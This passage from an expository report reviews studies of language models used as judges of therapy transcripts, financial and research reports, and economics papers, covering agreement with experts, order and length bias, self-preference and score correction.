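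Model judges don't always rank outputs in the same order as experts. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites a study of software that plays CBT patients for trainees. In that study, experts and model judges ranked two versions in opposite orders for how faithfully they portrayed a patient.

Length may have helped GPT-5.2, whose replies averaged 84 words across the full set of 320 moments, compared with 30 for the therapists' replies. In a similar result, using 195 questions from an online forum, health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers to physicians' in 78.6% of comparisons, which Quartz (2026) attributes to length. But length can't fully explain the model judge's scores in *Mind Companion*. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini averaged only 33 words and still scored 6.23 on the full set, compared with 4.67 for the therapists.

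A more basic problem is that a therapist's spoken reply isn't meant to stand alone. Kamber and colleagues point out that therapists use short remarks and body language, which come across poorly in a transcript. The professionals judged only 38% of the therapists' replies consistent with acceptance and commitment therapy, yet the transcripts came from a study in which the treatment had worked very well. If the therapist responds to the client's drop from 80 to 55 with "And what do you make of that?", a longer reply that names the feeling and suggests an exercise may well win the comparison. The short question might still help the client more, because the client then has to draw the conclusion.

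Researchers therefore have to choose between comparing single replies and comparing whole sessions. They can hold the client's words constant for only one reply, because the client will respond differently to different replies and the conversations will diverge. If they compare whole sessions, either the clients differ or the same client has already been through one session before starting the other. Random assignment, as in Limbic's trial, helps only on average, so a supervisor still can't tell which of two particular therapists did better if one client was eager to talk and the other was in tears.

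### Preferences that run in circles

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all outputs lie on a single line from weak to strong. This assumption can fail when judges value different things. In the invented example below, equal numbers of editors, pension funds and referees rank three articles on inflation.

| Judges | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | X | Y | Z |
| Pension funds | Y | Z | X |
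| Referees | Z | X | Y |

Article X beats article Y in two thirds of comparisons because editors and referees prefer it. Y beats article Z just as often. From these two results, the model predicts that X will beat Z 80% of the time, but X wins only a third of the time. Given all three results, the model assigns the articles equal strength and wrongly predicts a tie in every pair. A developer can check for this problem by fitting the model without some pairs and testing its predictions on them. If the predictions fail, a separate ranking for each group of judges will be more useful than one for everybody.

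Even a perfectly consistent ranking doesn't show whether the winner is good enough. Suppose two chatbots talk to the client who feels like a burden, and both overlook the client's remark about seeing no point in going to work anymore. One asks better questions about the friends and wins 70% of comparisons. Their scores would have the same gap of 0.85 if both chatbots had noticed the remark and handled it well.

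An *anchor*, here a recording whose quality the examiners have already agreed on, can supply the missing information. If they have agreed that a session only just passes, judges can compare new sessions with it, and a chatbot whose sessions usually lose should not treat patients. But the examiners can't establish the anchor's quality by comparison alone, so they still have to decide what a passing session requires.

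## Language models as judges of therapy sessions

Even after examiners have settled what a passing session requires, listening to sessions takes so long that most clinics check very few. Researchers have therefore tried giving a language model the transcript and the rating scale. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (Pillai, Roach and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60-minute CBT sessions between human therapists and patients with psychotic disorders.

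### From recording to score

Their procedure has six steps, and it would work in much the same way for the session about the friends.

1. The clinic records the session with the patient's consent.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the audio into text. Pillai and colleagues ran it on their own computers, so that no recording went to an outside company.
3. Other software removes names, places and similar details. The researchers also merged consecutive remarks by the same speaker, and cut fillers such as "um" and the therapist's brief replies such as "okay".
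4. The model receives the transcript with items from the Cognitive Therapy Scale for Psychosis, a relative of the CTRS with 60 yes-or-no items in ten groups of six. One item asks whether the therapist explicitly reviewed the previous week's homework.
5. For each item, the model copies out one or two relevant passages, or none if it finds none. Here it should find the client's account of writing to one friend and waiting three days for a reply.
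6. The model assesses whether the passages meet the item, and only then gives a 1 or a 0. A therapist who had good reason to leave something out also gets a 1.

The order of the last two steps matters, because a model that scores first can then justify whatever score it gave. Pillai and colleagues also tested scoring first, as well as a longer version in which a second copy of the model criticised each verdict before the first copy revised it.

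### What a transcript leaves out

One of the 60 items is whether the therapist's tone of voice was empathetic, which nobody can tell from text. Another is whether the therapist spoke without frequent hesitations, but the software had already deleted the "ums".

A transcript usually omits silence too. It shows that the client lowered the belief rating from 80 to 55, but not whether the client said "55" at once or after staring at the floor for twenty seconds. A supervisor watching the video would probably want the therapist to ask about the long pause. Time stamps could record its length, but not the client's facial expression.

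Automatic transcripts also get some words wrong. *Development and validation of large language model rating scales* (Eberhardt, Vehlen and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic transcripts of 342 German therapy sessions with transcripts typed by people and found about 27 errors per 100 words. The sentences still matched closely on a computed measure of meaning (0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1). But a single error can reverse what someone said, for example if the transcript omits the "not" in "I'm not a burden".

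Removing identities can also cause confusion. If the software replaces both friends' names with the same placeholder, the model can't tell whether the friend who asked for help with the move is also the one who took three days to reply. That makes it harder to judge whether the therapist drew on the right evidence.

What the client privately thought is missing too, as it would be from any recording.

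### Sixty items, thirty sessions

Two expert supervisors rated 30 of the study's 318 sessions, giving 1,800 verdicts on individual items. On the ten sessions that both supervisors rated, their verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.71. Pillai and colleagues compared the models with these verdicts using *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of the supervisors' yeses that the model matched and the share of their noes that it matched. A model that always answers yes scores 1 on the first share and 0 on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as chance.

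The best result, 0.72, came from Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, when it received six items at a time and extracted evidence before scoring. Its result fell to 0.67 when it scored before extracting evidence, and to 0.61 when it received all 60 items at once. The model's kappa with the supervisors was 0.46, well below the 0.71 between supervisors.

Smaller groups of items did not help the other two models, as the balanced accuracies for the evidence-first method show.

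| Model, from smallest to largest | Six items at a time | All 60 items at once |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Gemma4-26B | 0.67 | 0.69 |

The largest model did best when given all 60 items at once and a round of criticism, reaching 0.71. RAND's test of model judges likewise found that a list of separate items helped smaller models, but not larger ones, grade biology answers. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest model in this study also did worse with small groups of items. A developer who changes the model should probably retest how to divide the items. The 0.72 may be slightly too high, since it is the best of 45 combinations of model, grouping and method, all tried on the same 30 sessions.

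For a supervisor who wants to know what a therapist missed, 0.72 is less useful than it sounds. Suppose a therapist met 48 of the 60 items and missed 12, and the model classifies 72% of each group correctly. It will correctly report about nine items as missed and wrongly report about 13, so only about 39% of its criticisms would be justified.

Accuracy also varied greatly by skill. The model's balanced accuracy was 0.87 on social skills training, which involves role-plays that are easy to spot in a transcript. It was close to chance on guided discovery (0.55), feedback (0.54) and collaboration (0.53). Guided discovery may be hard to recognise in text because a therapist can use nearly the same words to ask an open question and to push the client towards an answer.

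Pillai and colleagues suggest that the model agreed with the supervisors less than the supervisors agreed with each other partly because the model had no information about tone of voice. But the paper also describes the supervisors as rating transcripts. If so, they couldn't hear the tone either, and something else must explain the gap.

### Correcting a lenient judge

A clinic may not need an accurate score for every session if it only wants to know how well its therapists do on average. In that case, it can use a small set of expert ratings to correct the model's bias. The method is called *prediction-powered inference*:

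*corrected average = model's average on unrated sessions + (experts' average − model's average on rated sessions)*

Suppose the model's ratings show therapists meeting 80% of items in the sessions that experts did not rate. In the sessions that experts also rated, the model's figure is 78% and the experts' is 68%. The model's ratings are ten points too high, so the corrected figure for the first group is 70%. The method also widens the margin of error to allow for the small number of expert ratings.

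Pillai and colleagues applied this to their 288 unrated sessions. The correction was about one percentage point for Qwen's best configuration. It was 24 to 28 points for the largest model when that model scored before explaining, because its scores gave therapists far too much credit.

The verdicts can be wrong even when the correction is small, because wrong yeses and wrong noes can cancel out in the average. This evidently happened with Qwen, whose kappa was only 0.46. The method also can't correct individual scores. A model that scores sessions ten points too high on average may score one trainee's session correctly and another's 20 points too high.

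### A check that needs no expert ratings

Pillai and colleagues also ran their judge on 102 sessions from a separate, ongoing trial. The same therapist conducted them all, delivering CBT in 57 and only supportive contact in the other 45, so differences between therapists can't explain a difference in scores. The CBT sessions scored higher on all five groups of CBT skills, and the difference was statistically significant for every group except, again, guided discovery.

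In the original study, the treatment manual schedules social skills training for weeks 7 and 8. The judge's average score for this training rose from 1.30 out of 6 in the earlier weeks to 3.22 in those two weeks.

These checks are valuable because they don't depend on any rater's opinion. They show that the judge responds to adherence, meaning whether a therapist used a technique. Competence is harder to test this way, because even a clumsy CBT session would contain more homework and talk about beliefs than a supportive conversation.

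### Why extremes are easier than the middle

Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, tested a model judge on the CTRS, which includes competence. The judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted with the scale and examples of each skill. The researchers built it mainly to train a therapy chatbot, but first compared it with experts. One of seven language models played the therapist in each of 116 conversations with simulated patients. Each conversation had only ten messages, which the researchers liken to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy. Two CBT practitioners, both co-authors of the study, gave 993 ratings without knowing which model had played the therapist.

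The judge's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the experts'. Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores: it is 1 if judge and expert put the conversations in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation ranged from 0.30 for setting an agenda to 0.67 for collaboration. The average covers nine of the 11 CTRS items. Huang and colleagues dropped the other two, guided discovery and the application of CBT techniques, because the two experts agreed too little about them.

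Scores depended heavily on which model did the judging. When three models scored an untrained chatbot on the same 30 conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave it 19% of the maximum on average, DeepSeek-R1 31% and o3-mini 44%. The same pass mark would therefore be stricter with some models than with others.

Next, Huang and colleagues applied the judge to 133 sessions led by human clinicians, from a public collection that labels 110 of them as high-quality and 23 as low-quality. Without seeing the labels, the judge separated the groups with an *AUC* of 0.93, which means that if we pick one session from each group at random, the high-quality one gets the higher score 93% of the time. That is a much stronger result than a correlation of 0.56, but on a much easier task.

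The high-quality sessions averaged 0.41 of the maximum score and the low-quality ones 0.13. That gap is about twice the typical spread of scores within either group, so the judge can make fairly large errors without putting two sessions in the wrong order. If scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, then:

*AUC = Φ(gap / (spread × √2))*

Here Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. An AUC of 0.93 requires a gap of 2.09 times the spread. Suppose two sessions differ in quality by only a quarter of that gap, and all the spread comes from the judge's errors. The judge would then order them correctly only 64% of the time. If part of the spread reflects real differences in quality, the judge's errors are smaller and it would do somewhat better.

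Most decisions concern sessions of middling quality. A training course can fail a therapist who insults clients without a model's help, and a developer usually compares a new chatbot with last year's, which was already polite and organised. The score of 0.41 also corresponds to about 27 out of 66 on the CTRS, well below the usual pass mark of 40. Either the judge's scoring is strict or many of the sessions weren't CBT. In both cases, the judge could sort the sessions correctly and still fail most of the good ones.

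Huang and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they tested whether superficial cues raise the judge's scores. They rewrote therapists' messages in 320 conversations, once to add CBT vocabulary and once to make the messages longer and smoother. Neither rewrite raised the average score. The judge therefore doesn't simply give higher scores for jargon or length, although subtler kinds of polish might still influence it.

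### Scores against patients' own reports

Eberhardt and colleagues tested a model's ratings of 1,131 therapy sessions against separate reports from patients and therapists. The sessions involved 155 patients at a German university clinic for CBT. The model, the small open Llama 3.1 8B, read each transcript in segments and answered 120 questions about how engaged the patient was, with scores from 0 to 100. An automatic procedure then chose eight of the questions for the final scale. Most of the eight concern homework and other effort between sessions, which the model could only infer from what the patient and therapist said.

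| What the researchers compared with the model's score | Who reported it | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation for therapy | Patient | 0.41 |
| Alliance | Patient | 0.38 |
| Alliance | Therapist | 0.41 |
| Effort between sessions | Therapist | 0.39 |
| Symptoms after session 25 | Patient | −0.30 |

Checking a model against patients' later symptom scores is a stronger test than checking it against human raters, because a rater and a model that read the same transcript with the same scale can make the same mistake. For example, both may take a client's "yes, that makes sense" for real agreement. The patient who fills in the symptom questionnaire knows whether it was. The symptom score also came about ten sessions after the average transcript, so it reflects events after most of the conversations the model had read.

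The procedure picked the eight questions partly because they correlated with these same measures, so the figures in the table look better than they would in new patients. To allow for this, Eberhardt and colleagues repeatedly chose questions using two thirds of the patients and tested them on the remaining third. All the relationships still held, but the one with later symptoms only just did, with a standardised effect of −0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.34 to −0.01).

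The scale also measures the client's engagement rather than the therapist's skill. A client who was less ill from the start might do more homework and report fewer symptoms later, whoever the therapist was. In the session about the friends, the model might give a middling score because the client wrote to only one of the two friends. Such a score could help a therapist notice a client losing interest, but it would be a poor basis for passing or failing the therapist. A developer could use the same design to measure competence by having a model rate the therapist and testing the ratings against clients' later symptoms.

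### Safety, empathy and what clinicians notice

In Li, Yao and colleagues' *CounselBench* (2025), 100 mental health professionals rated single replies to 100 questions from an online counselling site. Each question had one reply from a therapist and three from language models, and five professionals rated each reply. Eight models, all since superseded, then judged the same replies and consistently gave higher marks than the professionals did.

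The difference was greatest on safety. The professionals marked sentences that contained inappropriate medical advice, factual errors or harmful language. Of the sentences that at least two professionals marked, no model judge found more than 37.5% of those with inappropriate medical advice in any of the four sets of replies, and seven of the eight judges found none of those with harmful language. The professionals agreed well with one another (alpha was 0.72 for harmful language), so disagreement among them can't explain why the models missed so much.

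Li and colleagues also report that every model judge ranked Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4, while the professionals ranked it below. But the professionals' average scores were nearly tied, at 3.26 out of 5 for Gemini and 3.28 for GPT-4, so the missed sentences are much better evidence against the judges than this reversal.

The judge in TherapyGym had the opposite fault. It checked whether the therapist had failed to respond to a crisis, abuse or a severe problem in daily life, or had recommended medication. It caught 61 of the 71 failures that the experts had identified, but raised 68 false alarms. It also missed five of the 26 cases involving a risk of self-harm or harm to others. Such a judge could be useful if a clinician reviews every alarm, but as a grader it would mark down many therapists who had done nothing wrong.

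Explicit violations were easier to catch. Huang and colleagues inserted medication advice into 30 conversations, and the judge caught all 30. Omissions are harder because the grader first has to recognise that the therapist should have said something. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a model judge matched an expert on 77% of 30 replies to teenagers with mental health problems. They mostly disagreed when the expert inferred something the message didn't say explicitly. For example, if a judge takes the client's passing remark about no longer seeing any point in going to work as a complaint about the job, it won't penalise the therapist for moving on.

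*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared four model judges with three experts on replies that nine language models each wrote to the same 1,000 messages from people seeking help. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the experts in ranking the nine models, measured by an intraclass correlation (ICC) that ignores differences in strictness, and how much higher the judges' marks were than the experts' on a five-point scale.

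| Quality | ICC, range across the four judges | Judges' average minus experts' |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

The judges scored empathy too high but ranked the models on it much as the experts did. A developer could subtract the excess if it stays about the same for new models. The judges' safety rankings, however, were unreliable.

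Badawi and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet automate judgements of safety reliably. Their data fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because the experts saw little difference between the models. The experts' average safety scores for the nine models all lay between 4.46 and 4.96, and a range that narrow lowers an ICC by itself. The experts also worked quickly, spending five to ten minutes on ten replies, which left at most a minute to give each reply seven scores.

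Average scores are a poor way to study safety. If one in every hundred of a chatbot's replies is dangerous and gets a 1 instead of a 5, the chatbot's average falls by only 0.04. A developer needs to know whether the judge catches that one reply, which is what the sentence test in CounselBench measured.

### What agreement with experts proves

Researchers often consider a model judge good enough once it agrees with experts as well as the experts agree with one another. TherapyGym's judge nearly meets this standard, with a rank correlation of 0.56 compared with 0.58 between the two experts. Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025), in *MindEval*, report that their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was on a par with psychologists. Each simulated patient talked with three chatbots, and four psychologists and the judge scored every conversation. The lead authors work for Sword Health, a digital health company.

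For each patient, Pombal and colleagues checked whether two raters agreed on which of two chatbots had done better. Two of the four psychologists agreed 61% of the time on average, while the language model judge agreed with individual psychologists 66% of the time, probably slightly more often than a fifth psychologist would have. But random choices would agree about 50% of the time, so matching these psychologists is a low standard.

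A model can agree with experts better than they agree with one another, because random error in two experts' scores lowers a correlation more than error in one expert's. If a single expert's reliability is 0.58, the highest correlation we can expect with a judge that makes no errors is:

*√0.58 ≈ 0.76*

Compared with that, 0.56 leaves considerable room for improvement, even though it almost equals the correlation between the experts. Dividing 0.56 by 0.76 gives an estimated correlation of 0.74 with what the experts' ratings have in common. This estimate is rough because only 23 conversations had ratings from both experts.

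What the experts have in common may itself be only partly the quality we care about. Suppose half of the variance in their shared impression comes from therapeutic skill and the other half from how polished the therapist sounds, and the two are unrelated. A judge that measured polish perfectly and ignored skill would correlate with a single expert at:

*√0.5 × √0.58 ≈ 0.54*

TherapyGym found almost this result. The test with longer and smoother messages suggests that the real judge isn't this superficial, but the correlation of 0.56 alone could not show that.

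A language model's ratings of therapy sessions are more convincing when they come close to the average of several experts' ratings than when they match one expert's. But adding experts doesn't remove a bias they share, so comparing the model's ratings with patients' reports or between trial arms provides evidence that more expert ratings can't.

Adding models is cheaper, and some developers use a "jury" of three or more models and take the majority verdict or the average. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites a medical study in which such a jury agreed with clinicians more than the clinicians agreed with each other. It also cites a mental health study in which model judges agreed very little with people, and suggests that broad criteria and a ten-point scale may be why.

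Agreement among model judges can be misleading. Pillai and colleagues had a model write two versions of feedback for therapists, then asked two other models and three clinicians which version was clearer. The models agreed moderately (kappa 0.45), but the clinicians agreed no better than chance (average kappa −0.02). A developer who had asked only the models would have concluded that judges can reliably recognise clarity, even though the clinicians, who would be the ones using the feedback, couldn't agree on it.

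## Language models as judges of analytical writing

A transcript of a therapy session leaves out tone and silence, but a model judging an article sees the same words, figures and footnotes as an editor. If its grading is poor, missing evidence is unlikely to be the reason.

### Four tasks in reading an article

To grade the article about rents, the judge first has to keep the whole argument in mind. If the introduction forecasts core inflation of 2.5% and a table near the end shows 2.7%, each passage looks fine alone. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the bank JPMorganChase, found such contradictions in AI-written reports on company shares. One report assumed that revenue would grow by 8% a year, but its table showed revenue rising from $128.7 billion to $250 billion in seven years, which is 9.9% a year. The researchers hardly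 ever found this fault in professional analysts' reports. They suspect that AI research tools write the sections in parallel and never reconcile them.

The judge also has to check claims against their sources, because a claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it. Another AI-written report gave the correct price for a takeover, but the link it cited had never existed.

Omissions are harder to catch, as they are in therapy sessions, because nothing on the page shows that something is missing. The AI-written reports contained nearly every section the prompt asked for but left out company-specific figures, such as how many iPhones Apple was likely to sell.

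Finally, the judge has to weigh importance, for example whether one paragraph on wages is enough, and careful reading alone won't settle that.

### Long texts with expert verdicts

Most tests of model judges have used answers of a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduced LongJudgeBench, whose texts average about 9,250 tokens. Its 1,944 judging tasks come from six datasets of research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning and medical reviews. Experts had already scored, ranked or labelled the texts. Eight model judges tried to match the experts' verdicts, most of which were about which of two texts was better. Each judge worked without help, with a rubric, with a reference such as an expert's own report, or with both.

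The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, matched 67.4% of the verdicts. The average over all 32 combinations of judge and help was 56.4%, and guessing between two texts would give about 50%. Nobody has a reference for the article about rents, so the more relevant figure is the 62.1% that Qwen3-Max achieved on the same tasks with only a rubric.

Giving the judges a reference or a rubric helped most when the task was closest to checking an answer. On the chains of reasoning, a reference raised average accuracy from 54.9% to 81.7%, because the judge could compare the final answer with the correct one. On one set of research reports, rubrics raised average accuracy from 54.8% to 70.8%. On the medical reviews, where the experts had judged insight, rubrics lowered accuracy slightly, and the judges' accuracy averaged 49.8% across all conditions.

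Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the experts' ratings. Chen and colleagues commissioned ratings of 640 research documents for about $2,260, or $3.50 each, which can't have paid for much time on a 10,000-token text. The model judges did worst on that set, at 44.6%. Chen and colleagues also counted a task as failed if the text was too long for the judge or the judge refused to grade it.

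One case shows a fault that cheap labels don't explain. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, but most of it was general instructions for using the software and only a few sentences covered orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. An article on inflation could be overrated in the same way if it gave a thorough history of rent indices but only one sentence on whether cheaper leases outweigh rising pay.

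Accuracy generally fell as texts got longer in only three of the six datasets, so length alone was not the problem.

### Grading financial reports

Haque and colleagues tested judges on work much closer to the article about rents. They collected 100 reports by professional analysts at two firms, covering 25 large American companies, and had four AI research tools write about the same companies and quarters. Graders marked each report as poor, fair, good or excellent on four qualities:

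- comprehensiveness, meaning that the report covers the expected sections and the figures that matter in that industry;
- coherence, including agreement between text and tables;
- quality of assumptions, which should be explicit, justified and tested against other scenarios;
- analytical depth, meaning that the report explains causes, deals with uncertainty and draws conclusions an investor can use.

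Grading a single report took each expert tens of hours, so the researchers had eight experts grade only 32 AI-written reports, with at least two experts per report. They compared the experts' grades with those of three model judges.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 0.16 |

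The 80% agreement is less impressive than it looks. When GPT-5 later graded a larger set, the four tools' average grades for comprehensiveness all lay between 2.00 and 2.09, where 2 means "fair". If the experts' grades were clustered in the same way, a judge that graded everything "fair" would often have agreed with them. High correlations are harder to get by luck, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were close behind GPT-5's. Gemini probably ranked the reports much as the experts did but used the four grades differently.

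Haque and colleagues report agreement rates separately for each tool that wrote the reports, and GPT-5's ranged from 75% to 85%. The rates pool the four qualities, so we can't tell from them which quality judges grade worst. The results on medical reviews suggest it is insight, while the tests of single rubric items and of model referees described below suggest logic and importance.

GPT-5's grades were also a poor guide to which tools would forecast well. Among the four tools, Gemini's and Perplexity's reports got the highest average grades in the comparison with the first firm, but they had the largest average errors in predicting the companies' finances (23% and 28%). Grok's reports tied for the lowest grade but had the smallest error (17%). Four tools are far too few to establish a pattern, but a pension fund that wants an accurate inflation forecast shouldn't assume that the better-graded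 article contains it.

### One rubric item at a time

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can tell if a text meets one particular requirement. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 pairs, each consisting of an output and one rubric item. In 1,615 of them the output is a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens, and in the rest it is a record of an AI coding agent at work, averaging 49,400. Two groups of people labelled every pair separately and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81). The researchers rechecked the pairs on which the groups disagreed.

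Judges did far better here than on LongJudgeBench. On research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best of 18 models, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%. The human annotators averaged 94.5% against the final labels. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 led the models with 89.4%, just below the human annotators' 90.5%.

The choice of items explains much of the difference. Peng and colleagues removed items that called for a subjective preference, relied on missing information or combined several conditions. They would have kept an item like "the forecast has a number and a date" but removed "the author gives wages enough weight". On the remaining items, judges still tended to do worse on logic and facts than on format and numbers. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 95.1% on format and 86.4% on logic.

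Small error rates also add up over a long rubric. If a judge is right about each item 94.7% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 20 items of a rubric right is 0.947²⁰, or about 34%. The total score may still be close to correct, because wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out.

Peng and colleagues inspected the mistakes and found two main kinds. Judges accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole requirement, or they added requirements that the item didn't contain. For the article about rents, a judge would make the first kind of mistake by passing an item on wages and import prices when the author estimated only the effect of wages. A judge would make the second kind by failing that item because the author didn't use the word "risk".

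Putting several items into one request saves money. On research reports, this changed accuracy by between −6.5 and +2.3 points, depending on the model and the number of items. On the much longer coding records, every model lost accuracy once a request held four or five items, often by more than ten points. An article of several thousand words is closer in length to the research reports.

Another common technique is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. If the judge is right with probability *p* each time, then:

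*probability that a majority of three is right = p³ + 3p² × (1 − p)*

For *p* = 0.8 this gives 0.90, but for *p* = 0.3 it gives 0.22, so voting makes a judge that usually gets an item wrong even more likely to be wrong. On research reports, the six models tested gained at most 1.2 points from voting. On coding records, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained up to 4.5 points, mostly within the first five votes, but GPT-OSS-120B lost 3.6 points with nine votes. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the items, and extra votes made those errors more consistent.

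Combining votes from different models should help more. On research reports, the sets of items that the three leading judges got wrong overlapped by only 16.1%, so two judges could often outvote the third when it was wrong.

### Order, length and a familiar style

Judges also react to things that have no bearing on quality. *Order bias* is a tendency to prefer a text because it comes first or because it comes second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured it by showing 21 models the same pairs of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while the small model Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2 points, choosing its favoured position about 69% of the time.

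Those answers average only about 200 tokens. The order in which two texts are presented can matter much more when they are long. Chen and colleagues counted how often swapping the two texts changed which one a judge preferred.

| Judge | Creative writing | Medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
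| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

A judge that chose at random would contradict itself on half of the pairs, so several of these judges provided little or no useful information on many of the comparisons. A developer can show the judge every pair in both orders and average the results. This removes the advantage of position, but the developer still can't tell which text is better when the judge reverses itself.

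*Length bias* is a preference for longer texts regardless of their content. Norman and colleagues found almost none, with a correlation between the difference in length and the verdict below 0.011 for all 21 models. They warn against generalising, because they used one set of instructions and one measure of length. The 12,000-token answer about the catalyst suggests that long texts can still get credit just for how much they cover.

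*Self-preference* means that a judge favours outputs by the same model, or in a style like its own. Norman and colleagues cite a 2024 study that demonstrated it but did not measure it themselves. A simple comparison of scores can't reveal it, because the judge's own outputs may really be better. A developer needs expert scores for both groups of texts:

*self-preference = (judge's score − experts' score) for its own outputs − (judge's score − experts' score) for other outputs*

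GPT-5's scores for the financial reports are current but indirect evidence that it doesn't strongly favour its own developer. It gave the reports by OpenAI's research tool an average of 2.02 out of 4, tied for the lowest of the four tools, and gave Google's 2.31. GPT-5 could still have a mild preference, since OpenAI's tool ran on an older model, o3, and its reports may have deserved less than 2.02.

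### Consistent without being right

A judge can return the same verdict every time a developer repeats a request and still judge badly. One that always picked the first article would be perfectly consistent, regardless of the articles' quality. Norman and colleagues tested whether consistent judges are also unbiased, using about 541,000 judgements. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test–retest reliability in the study, 0.992 on a scale where 1 means perfect repetition, but also the largest order bias.

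A judge that agreed with people on one kind of task did not necessarily do well on another, either. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on a benchmark of human preferences, but twentieth on one where the better answer was objectively correct. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all three benchmarks.

Norman and colleagues also stress that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. On the preference benchmark, a judge that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of the drop, because 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.70 when a judge chooses between two answers and would be right half the time by luck. The agreement figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, and the kappa apparently includes them, so part of the gap probably comes from judges picking a winner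 where people saw none.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) also tested consistency, by making small edits to texts. Some edits changed what a claim said, and others changed only the register. People decided which way each change of substance should move the verdict. Among seven judges in four fields, the steady ones scored 0.945 for ignoring changes of register but only 0.319 for responding to changes of substance. They noticed when a claim became broader but largely missed it when a claim became more definite. In the article about rents, a pension fund would want a grader to notice if "inflation may fall to 2.5%" became "inflation will fall to 2.5%".

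A developer can correct some of these faults after scoring. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) first test whether a judge is consistent, then whether it agrees with people. If the judge is merely too generous, they recommend rescaling its scores. Rescaling doesn't help if the judge measures a different quality from the one people have in mind.

### Language models as referees

In academic economics, language models' ratings can be compared with journals' earlier decisions about what to publish. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four language models rate 1,220 papers without the names of authors or journals. The sample consisted of 1,000 recent articles from 100 ranked economics journals, 100 from unranked journals and 120 fakes written by language models. Average ratings fell steadily from the most prestigious journals to the least.

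Published articles make the test easier because they have already been refereed. An article in a leading journal may have gone through several rounds of revision, and the models may have recognised the results of that work rather than the promise editors saw in the first draft. The fakes are another reason for caution, because those written by Claude were the most likely to get the highest quality ratings.

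In a second experiment, the researchers attached different names to the same papers. Three of the four models gave higher ratings when the author was famous, and all four favoured elite institutions such as MIT. Human referees do this too, perhaps more strongly. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a field experiment in which 65.4% of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance paper when they saw only a little-known author's name, 48.2% when they saw no name, and 22.6% when they saw a Nobel laureate's. Editors can remove names before a model reads the paper, though well-known authors may be recognisable from the text.

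Lu, Luo and Yu (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, avoided the problem of revised texts by having GPT-4o referee the conference drafts of papers from the 2024 finance meetings of two American economic organisations. Their three-sentence prompt asked for a report, a recommendation, an overall score, and separate scores for originality, significance, correctness and exposition (how clearly the paper is written). They averaged four attempts for each paper, then checked which papers the three leading finance journals had published within two years.

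Of the 276 papers in the main analysis, 18 (6.5%) had appeared there. A paper whose overall score was one standard deviation higher was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be among them, after adjustment for the authors' institutions, publication records and editorial posts. Lu and colleagues repeated the test with the newer GPT-5. The table converts their coefficients into odds ratios. A value of 2 means the odds of publication double when the score is one standard deviation higher, and 1 means no relation.

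| Score | GPT-4o (95% interval) | GPT-5 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.0 (1.0–3.9) | 2.0 (1.1–3.5) |
| Exposition | 1.9 (1.2–3.2) | 1.6 (0.9–2.9) |
| Originality | 0.9 (0.6–1.4) | 0.9 (0.6–1.3) |
| Significance | 0.9 (0.5–1.4) | 1.5 (0.8–2.6) |

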